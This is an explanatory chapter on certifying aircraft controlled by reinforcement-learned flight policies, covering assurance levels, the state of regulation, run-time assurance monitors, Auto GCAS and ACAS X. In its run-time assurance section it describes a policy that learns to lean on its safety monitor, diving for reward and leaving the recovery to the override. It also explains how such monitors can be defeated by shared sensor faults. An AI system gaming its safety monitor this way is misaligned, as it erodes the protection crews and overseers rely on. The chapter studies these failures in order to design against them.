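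If the search finds another unfamiliar manoeuvre, the same four questions apply. After several rounds in which each fix creates a new problem, restricting where the policy may fly is probably better than adjusting the reward again.

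## Certifying an aircraft whose policy does not fly like a pilot

Certification is an authority's formal finding that an aircraft is safe enough for its intended use. The X-62A can fly agents without certifying them, because its safety trips and safety pilot protect the crew whatever the agent does. An aircraft that enters service with a learned policy needs a stronger safety case. Little in the certification rules would stop it from flying unlike a pilot, so the much harder part is providing the evidence they require about its software.

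### What certification asks for

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) requires the designer of an aircraft system to show that the system performs its intended function and that any failures are mitigated to an acceptable level. The agency expects these rules to be adequate for learned software too, according to its July 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*.

The acceptable level depends on how bad the failure would be. For airliners, the usual figures are:

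| Severity | Example | Highest probability per flight hour | Assurance level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | The aircraft dives into the ground | 10⁻⁹ | A |
| Hazardous | A few people suffer serious injuries | 10⁻⁷ | B |
| Major | The crew's workload rises significantly | 10⁻⁵ | C |
| Minor | The crew has slightly more to do | 10⁻³ | D |
| No safety effect | A display shows the wrong shade of blue | No limit | E |

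Failure probabilities suit parts that wear out or break at random. Software fails the same way every time the same conditions occur, so engineers normally assign it an assurance level instead of a failure probability. The level sets how much evidence the developer must produce.

The level also depends on the aircraft. The FAA suggests level D may be enough for a system on a small drone, even if its failure could lead to loss of control. In an airliner, the same failure would call for level A. A strange manoeuvre from the same network could therefore be fairly easy to approve in the drone but almost impossible to approve in the airliner.

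### Where the evidence runs out

For conventional software, much of the evidence comes from tracing code to requirements. Engineers start with a requirement for the aircraft, such as staying above a minimum height. From that they derive a requirement for the flight-control system, then one for the software, and then write code to meet it. An auditor can pick any line of code and check which requirement it serves, and a line that serves none is suspect.

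The last step of this chain, tracing the implementation back to its requirements, fails for a neural network. The FAA gives the example of a large network whose thousands of weights are used in basic arithmetic but can't be traced to any higher requirement. The designer can say what the policy must achieve, but not which weights keep the aircraft above its minimum height.

The usual measure of test coverage also fails. Conventional software contains branches, such as "if the height is below 1,000 feet, pull up", and a test set that never enters a branch leaves it untested. In a neural network, every input exercises all the nodes to some degree. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer) points out that a single test can therefore achieve 100% coverage.

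Engineers also have to list the ways a system can fail and work out the effects of each. The FAA warns that they may not even be able to identify a network's abnormal behaviour in advance. It suggests stress testing the network extensively on its own, then testing it further in the system and the aircraft.

Reinforcement learning allows partial traceability, since a team can trace each reward term to a requirement and check that every requirement is covered by a term or a limit. This would have exposed the missing penalty for closeness in the AlphaDogfight Trials. But the policy may have learned something other than what the reward encouraged.

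The FAA and NASA are studying an alternative that relies on three "overarching properties". *Intent* means the stated function is what people want. *Correctness* means the system performs that function in foreseeable conditions. *Innocuity* means anything the system does beyond that function is harmless. An unfamiliar manoeuvre is mostly a question of innocuity, because the aircraft does what was required, such as turning left, but in a way nobody specified. The FAA calls innocuity the largest challenge for AI.

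### Where the rules assume a pilot

None of this requires human-like flying. The FAA tells developers to treat AI as an algorithm, not as a person, because a pilot who thinks of the software as another human will expect it to fail as a human would. The pilot needs to know the software's actual modes and malfunctions.

Some rules nevertheless rely on there being a pilot, or on pilots' habits.

When two aircraft meet head-on, US rules require both to turn right. The rule applies to the aircraft's course, so a policy could obey it by banking left and pushing into negative g, which would turn the aircraft right. But the other pilot would see the left bank first and might turn the wrong way. A policy that turned left because its reward was the same in both directions would break the rule. Designers need to put such rules into the requirements, because a policy won't learn them in a simulator without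 other traffic.

**Handling qualities.** An airliner must be controllable without exceptional skill, alertness or strength, and test pilots judge whether it is. Because this is a test of an aircraft flown by a human, it doesn't apply to the policy's own flying, but it still matters for any aircraft a crew may have to take over.

When the crew takes over from an airliner's autopilot under normal conditions, the disengagement must cause no more than a minor disturbance. Tests of autopilot failures allow the pilot time to react after recognising the failure, typically three seconds in cruise. This allowance assumes that a failure looks different from normal operation. If an aircraft at 700 feet per second begins a −2 g push from level flight, its flight path steepens downward by more than 20 degrees in three seconds. A pilot who has learned that the policy sometimes does this may take longer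 than three seconds to decide that something is wrong.

A certification team can therefore ignore flying style in most areas, but it has to examine these three closely. They may matter little for an uncrewed aircraft away from other traffic.

### The state of the rules in autumn 2026

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has gone furthest towards written guidance. It sorts AI systems into three levels by the role people play: level 1 systems assist a person, level 2 systems act under human oversight, and level 3 systems act with little or no human intervention. An evasion policy that a crew oversees would be level 2, and the same policy in an uncrewed aircraft would probably be level 3.

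EASA published the second issue of its AI concept paper in March 2024 and a proposed third issue on 3 June 2026, according to a paper it presented to Asian and Pacific regulators (EASA, 2026). The third issue, which is guidance and still a proposal, is the first to cover reinforcement learning and level 3 systems. EASA took comments on it until 12 August (EASA, 2026).

EASA's formal rule proposal, NPA 2025-07, is narrower. Published on 10 November 2025 in response to the EU's AI Act, it covers levels 1 and 2 and supervised and unsupervised learning, according to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*. EASA intends to add reinforcement learning later. A second proposal, due in 2026, would apply the framework to particular areas of aviation.

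Industry is writing its own standard jointly through SAE International, which calls it ARP6983, and EUROCAE, which calls it ED-324. According to the committee's slides, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), the first issue will cover only supervised learning that stops before the system enters service, at level C or below. The second issue will address reinforcement learning. The committee aimed to publish the first issue in June 2026, but EUROCAE lists it as a draft with a target date of 31 December 2026.

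The FAA distinguishes "learned" AI, which stays fixed in service, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing. It doesn't treat reinforcement learning separately, so a policy with frozen weights counts as learned. Each new version needs its own safety assurance, which would be hard to combine with Centaur's weekly updates or the X-62A's overnight ones. In 2024, the agency thought agreed methods for high-criticality learned systems might be possible in three to five years.

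The FAA planned to publish position papers on specific uses of machine learning in early 2026 and gave no date for general guidance. On 28 September 2026, its *Aircraft Certification Service (AIR) Draft Policy Open for Comment* page listed no drafts. The agency may still have finished some papers already or made agreements with individual companies. *FAA, EASA To Streamline Advanced Aviation Approvals* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the leaders of the two agencies will regularly review their work on certification pathways and flight-deck automation.

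| Instrument | Date and status | Does it cover reinforcement learning? |
|---|---|---|
| EASA concept paper, issue 2 | March 2024, guidance | Not fully |
| EASA concept paper, issue 3 | June 2026, proposed | Yes |
| EASA NPA 2025-07 | November 2025, proposed rules | Not yet |
| ARP6983 / ED-324, issue 1 | Draft, due December 2026 | No |
| FAA roadmap | July 2024, plan | Only as one kind of learned AI |
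| MIL-HDBK-516C (US military) | December 2014, handbook | No specific criteria |
| US Directive 3000.09 | January 2023 edition, in force when issued | Doesn't depend on the training method |
| UK JSP 936 | November 2024, defence policy | Includes AI generally |

The examples are far from a flight policy. In the first American case, Collins Aerospace built a small network that recommends a cruising height to the pilot, and deliberately chose level D. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe the company's submission to the FAA, which set out the network's design, operating conditions, training data and test results. The FAA agreed in an approved "issue paper" how this evidence could satisfy the existing rules. A pilot can ignore a poor recommendation from this network, but an uncrewed aircraft has nobody aboard to override a policy that moves the controls.

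Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA will initially accept no machine-learning components at levels A or B, which cover the most severe failures, and that a component doesn't get a lower level for being a small part of a larger system. A policy with full control of a crewed aircraft would normally be at level A or B, and so would be excluded.

Guidance for supervised learning can't simply be carried over to reinforcement learning, because it revolves around data. Developers must show that their training examples are accurate, complete and representative. A flight policy generates its own examples in a simulator. The nearest equivalents would be:

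| What supervised learning needs | Nearest equivalent for a flight policy |
|---|---|
| Representative data | Realistic aircraft, weather, sensors and opponents in the simulator |
| Correct labels | A reward that agrees with the real objective |
| A separate test set | Opponents and starting states left out of training, and a second simulator |
| The same behaviour after transfer to the aircraft's computer | The same, including the rounding differences that changed simulated dogfights |
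| A limit on errors with new data | No accepted equivalent |

The last row is the hardest because a flight policy's commands affect the state it encounters next, whereas a network that reads runway images has no influence on which image comes next. One odd command can therefore take the aircraft into conditions that no test set contained.

### Military aircraft

EASA's rules and the AI Act don't apply to military aircraft, whose operators usually certify them through their own authorities. In the United States, MIL-HDBK-516C lists airworthiness criteria for everything from structures to software, and each programme selects and tailors the ones that apply. The criteria in the 2014 edition, published before AI agents flew fighters, include safe, tested flight-control software, but each programme has to argue how a neural network can meet them.

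Directive 3000.09 concerns whether people exercise appropriate judgement over the use of force, rather than airworthiness. It requires realistic testing of autonomous weapons, retesting after changes and, for some systems, senior review before development and fielding. A policy that only dodges missiles raises airworthiness questions but uses no force. Centaur, whose outputs include engaging targets, would raise both issues, and approval on one would not cover the other.

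The United Kingdom puts more weight on a written argument. Its Military Aviation Authority requires a safety case for an air system, a structured argument with supporting evidence that the system is safe for a particular use in a particular environment. The defence ministry's JSP 936 adds requirements for dependable AI. A safety case suits an unfamiliar manoeuvre fairly well because the team can argue directly that the manoeuvre is safe, but it leaves a lot to the reviewers' judgement.

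### How run-time assurance works

If nobody can show that the policy is always safe, a team can put something simpler in charge of safety. In run-time assurance, a verified monitor watches the aircraft and overrides the policy before it breaks a limit. ASTM International publishes a standard practice for this, F3269, first issued in 2017 for uncrewed aircraft and revised in 2021. Its architecture has these main parts:

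1. The complex function, here the learned policy, which flies the aircraft most of the time.
2. A safety monitor, which uses trusted measurements to predict whether the aircraft is about to lose its last safe way out.
3. A switch, which takes control from the policy when the monitor calls for it.
4. A recovery controller, which flies a simple manoeuvre back to safety.

The policy can remain a network that nobody fully understands. Engineers must verify the other three parts by conventional methods, as rigorously as the danger requires, and check the sensors that those parts rely on.

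The attraction is clearest in numbers. Suppose the policy would break a critical limit p times per flight hour, and the protective parts fail with probability q each time they are needed. The rate of accidents is then about

$$r = p\,q$$

If q = 10⁻⁶, the policy needs p = 10⁻³ to reach 10⁻⁹ per hour. By the rule of three, a team could support that value of p with about 3,000 representative, failure-free hours, but would need three billion to show 10⁻⁹ for the policy alone. The harder number to establish is now q, for which engineers can use tracing, coverage tests and perhaps formal proof.

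The multiplication is valid only if q is the probability that the monitor fails when the policy goes wrong. A faulty height sensor could make the policy dive and also give the monitor a reading that looks safe. In that case q is close to 1, however good the monitor's software is.

### When the monitor must act

For example, a policy might put an uncrewed aircraft with a 5,000-foot floor into a 30-degree dive at 700 feet per second. The recovery controller reduces the load to zero, rolls the wings level at 120 degrees per second, and then pulls 4 g. The load takes half a second to build, and the monitor checks the aircraft ten times a second, so it may detect the danger a tenth of a second late.

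During this delay t, the aircraft falls freely and loses

$$V t \sin\gamma + \tfrac{1}{2} g t^2$$

where V is its speed, γ the dive angle and g the acceleration due to gravity. Gravity also makes the dive faster and steeper, and the pull-out has to start from this worse state. The height lost in the pull-out follows from the earlier formula. The team adds 100 feet in case the measured height is wrong.

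| | Wings level | Banked 135° |
|---|---|---|
| Delay before the 4 g pull | 0.6 s | 1.7 s |
| Height lost during the delay | 216 ft | 652 ft |
| Height lost in the pull-out | 744 ft | 904 ft |
| Allowance for height error | 100 ft | 100 ft |
| Monitor must act at | 6,060 ft | 6,656 ft |
| Time left when passing 8,000 ft | 5.5 s | 3.8 s |

A monitor that assumed level wings would act about 600 feet too late for the banked aircraft, which would bottom out at around 4,500 feet. A policy that flies unlike a pilot may often be in attitudes that the monitor's designers thought unusual, so the team should calculate the threshold for every attitude the policy can reach.

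The switch also needs a rule for handing control back to the policy. If it does this as soon as the aircraft is just above the threshold, the policy may dive again and control will keep switching back and forth. A simple remedy is to wait until the aircraft is climbing and is, say, 500 feet above the threshold.

The FAA wants to know whether the monitor's model in such a system is right, how confident anyone can be in the backup, and why the backup isn't the primary system if it can guarantee safety. A backup that rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up can keep it from hitting the ground but can't evade a missile, so it can't serve as the primary system here.

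### The record of Auto GCAS

Auto GCAS, the F-16's automatic ground-collision avoidance system, is the best evidence that an override can work in fast jets. The US Air Force began fielding it in 2014. It acts only when it calculates that almost no time is left to avoid the ground, and then pulls about 5 g. In 2016 it rescued a trainee over Arizona who had passed out in a hard turn. The Air Force has since credited it with saving more than ten pilots.

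The system's designers put their priorities in an unusual order. The system must first do no harm, then stay out of the pilot's way, and only then prevent collisions. It therefore waits longer than a pilot would normally dare to. The designers accept some crashes that an earlier warning might have prevented so that pilots will leave the system switched on.

Auto GCAS's record is encouraging, with two reservations. First, counting a "save" means judging that the pilot would not have recovered alone, although that is hard to doubt when the pilot is unconscious. Second, the system protects human pilots, who rarely fly close to its threshold on purpose. A learned policy has no such tendency to stay clear of the threshold, so a system that seldom interferes with pilots might interfere with a policy constantly.

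### How run-time assurance goes wrong

A monitor that allows for the worst case will sometimes take over when the policy could have recovered safely. In the banked example, a policy that can pull 6 g needs about 360 feet less height to recover than the monitor, which assumes 4 g. The monitor would take over whenever the policy used that extra room. If a missile is close, an unneeded wings-level pull-up could get the aircraft shot down. A team should count the unneeded interventions on the policy's own flights and check what harm each could cause.

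The policy can also learn to rely on the floor monitor. If it trains with the monitor switched on and receives no penalty for triggering it, it may learn to dive hard to gain speed and leave the pull-out to the monitor. Every training flight is safe and the reward goes up. But if the policy now triggers the monitor ten times an hour instead of once in 1,000 hours, the accident rate in the earlier calculation rises from 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁵ per hour.

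Penalising the policy each time the monitor intervenes removes much of its incentive to rely on the monitor. Engineers should also run the policy in simulation with the monitor off, to see what it would have done, and make approval conditional on a maximum intervention rate. If the rate rises in service, the safety calculation no longer holds, even if no aircraft has crashed.

The third weakness is that a monitor enforces only the limits someone has written into it, which tuning can't fix. The X-62A's left turn could stay within every limit on height and load and still mislead a wingman, or leave the crew unfit to take over. Monitors can also conflict. A floor monitor may pull the aircraft up into the path of another aircraft that a separation monitor would steer it away from, so the team has to decide which monitor takes priority and test the combination.

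Zacharias (2024), in *Agility Matters*, reasonably calls run-time assurance a useful tool for enforcing boundaries on autonomous systems. It works best against dangers that people can define as a boundary, such as the ground.

### ACAS X, an optimised system that reached approval

Authorities have already accepted avoidance manoeuvres that engineers did not specify themselves. The older collision-avoidance system, TCAS, follows rules that experts developed over many years. For its successor, ACAS X, researchers at MIT Lincoln Laboratory wrote a probability model of how aircraft move and set penalties for undesirable outcomes, and a computer used these to work out which manoeuvres to advise.

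It does this backwards from a possible collision. If C is the immediate cost of giving advice a in state s, and P gives the chance of each next state s′, the total expected cost is

$$J(s,a) = C(s,a) + \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,\min_{a'} J(s',a')$$

The computer calculates a penalty for each possible piece of advice in every state on a grid and stores the results in a table. In flight, the system estimates its state and looks up the advice with the lowest penalty. This calculation is closer to conventional optimisation than to training a network, because its model is written down and anyone can inspect the table. The FAA, however, describes the underlying risk models as products of machine learning.

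Pilots and operators would find a system that only minimised collisions very annoying, because it would issue alerts that prove unnecessary, instructions to climb or descend through the other aircraft's height, and advice that reverses a few seconds later. Controllers would have to deal with aircraft leaving their assigned heights for no good reason. The developers penalised such advice, simulated large numbers of encounters, reviewed the results with people from aviation, and adjusted the penalties.

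Suppose, as an invented example, that a system gives a collision a penalty of 1 and chooses the manoeuvre with the lowest expected penalty. Climbing through the other aircraft's height leaves a collision probability of 0.001, and descending away from it leaves 0.003, so the system chooses the climb. If developers add a penalty of 0.005 for crossing the other aircraft's height, the climb's total rises to 0.006 and the system chooses the descent. Pilots then get the advice they expect, but the risk of collision in this situation is three times as high. The developers have to check across all encounters that such trades are worth making.

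In 2018, RTCA and EUROCAE, which write technical standards for aviation, published a standard for approving the airliner version and included the optimised logic in it. A manufacturer has to show that its equipment implements that logic correctly, which is an ordinary software task. The argument that the logic itself is safe has to be made only once, and it drew on simulated encounters, comparisons with TCAS, stress testing and flight tests.

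ACAS X is a good precedent for retuning an objective when people object to a manoeuvre, and for approving optimised behaviour on evidence of performance. It is a weaker precedent for approving a fighter policy, because it chooses from a short list of climbs and descents and a pilot normally carries out its advice. Its designers could also compare it with an older system and had years of radar data on ordinary traffic. The early neural networks built to replace the lookup table in ACAS Xu, the version for unmanned aircraft, still allowed collisions.

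### A sample argument for turning by pushing

In this invented example, a team wants to approve a negative-g turn for an uncrewed aircraft on a military range. The team starts with a narrow claim that version 14 of the policy may turn by pushing to −2 g above 5,000 feet, in a block of airspace with no other aircraft.

| Claim | Evidence | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Intent: the requirements describe a good turn | Pilots and engineers agreed the required path, load and height before seeing the policy fly | They may have forgotten something |
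| Correctness: the policy meets them | The push keeps its advantage in two simulators, and 60 pushes in flight stayed within −2.2 g | Up to 5% of pushes could still exceed the limit |
| Innocuity: the push does no other harm | The engine runs normally at −2 g, fatigue stays within budget, and a directed search found no new failures | The search may have missed one |
| Backup: the monitor recovers the aircraft if the policy fails | Engineers traced and tested its software, and it worked in 40 deliberate activations | A sensor fault could defeat both |
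| Scope: the aircraft flies only what the team assessed | The computer checks the policy's digital fingerprint and the airspace boundary | An urgent update could put pressure on people to skip the checks |

The next step is to see whether the doubts are small enough. If the aircraft pushes once an hour, the 60 clean flights allow up to 0.05 exceedances per hour. Assume the worst, that each would destroy the aircraft unless the monitor stepped in. If the range accepts one such loss in 100,000 hours, then

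$$0.05\,q \le 10^{-5}, \quad\text{so}\quad q \le 2\times10^{-4}$$

The monitor may fail at most once in 5,000 activations, which is demanding but believable for simple, well-tested equipment. The 40 deliberate activations are far too few to demonstrate that rate by themselves, so most of the evidence has to come from analysis of the monitor's design.

The same evidence would not be enough for an aircraft carrying passengers. To meet a limit of 10⁻⁹ per hour, q would have to be 2 × 10⁻⁸, and no one could credibly claim that for a monitor that shares an aircraft, a power supply and probably some sensors with the policy. If there were a crew, the assessment would also have to return to the questions about takeover and the hard pull after negative g.

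The team has to state what would overturn its argument. One push beyond −2.2 g in service, or more interventions than the team predicted, should suspend the approval until someone has explained it. A new version of the policy should also suspend the approval, however small the change.

### Can the argument work without understanding the network?

Some people think a learned policy can be certified on its performance alone. The rules set performance requirements, and SAE International and EUROCAE treat safety in machine learning as synonymous with performance at set thresholds and accepted levels of error. The FAA's plan includes a possible industry standard for validating some learned systems as black boxes, by testing only their inputs and outputs. On this view, the table above contains everything that matters, because knowing which weights produced the push would not make the wing stronger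 or the monitor faster.

Examiners can license pilots without understanding their brains because they know a lot about how people fail, being people themselves and having seen many others fly. Supporters sometimes cite this as a precedent for certifying a network, but the analogy is poor. A network that flies well at 10,000 feet might suddenly fly badly at 10,100, which wouldn't happen with a pilot. The FAA's warning against treating software as a person applies here too.

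Others think tests are not enough. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA expects developers to be able to explain a safety-related system's outputs to an appropriate extent, and to add safety measures where full insight isn't possible. An engineer who doesn't know why the policy pushes can't predict where else it will push, so the claim that pushing is harmless depends on a search that may have covered the wrong conditions. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (June 2026) supports their caution. It examines run-time assurance among other methods and still concludes that safety-critical use needs significant advances in certification.

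Waiting for that understanding could delay the technology's use. Kerianne Hobbs, who leads work on safe autonomy at AFRL, told Zacharias that the X-62A flights showed her that what she knew about traditional verification "wasn't going to help us use this technology fast". Current explanation methods are also too unreliable to justify certification, so demanding an explanation could produce a plausible story but little extra safety.

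The first view seems right for the push on the range, where the worst outcome is a lost aircraft and a monitor can guard the height and load limits. The second view is stronger for a crewed aircraft in shared airspace, where the harm may come from surprising someone, which no monitor has a limit for.
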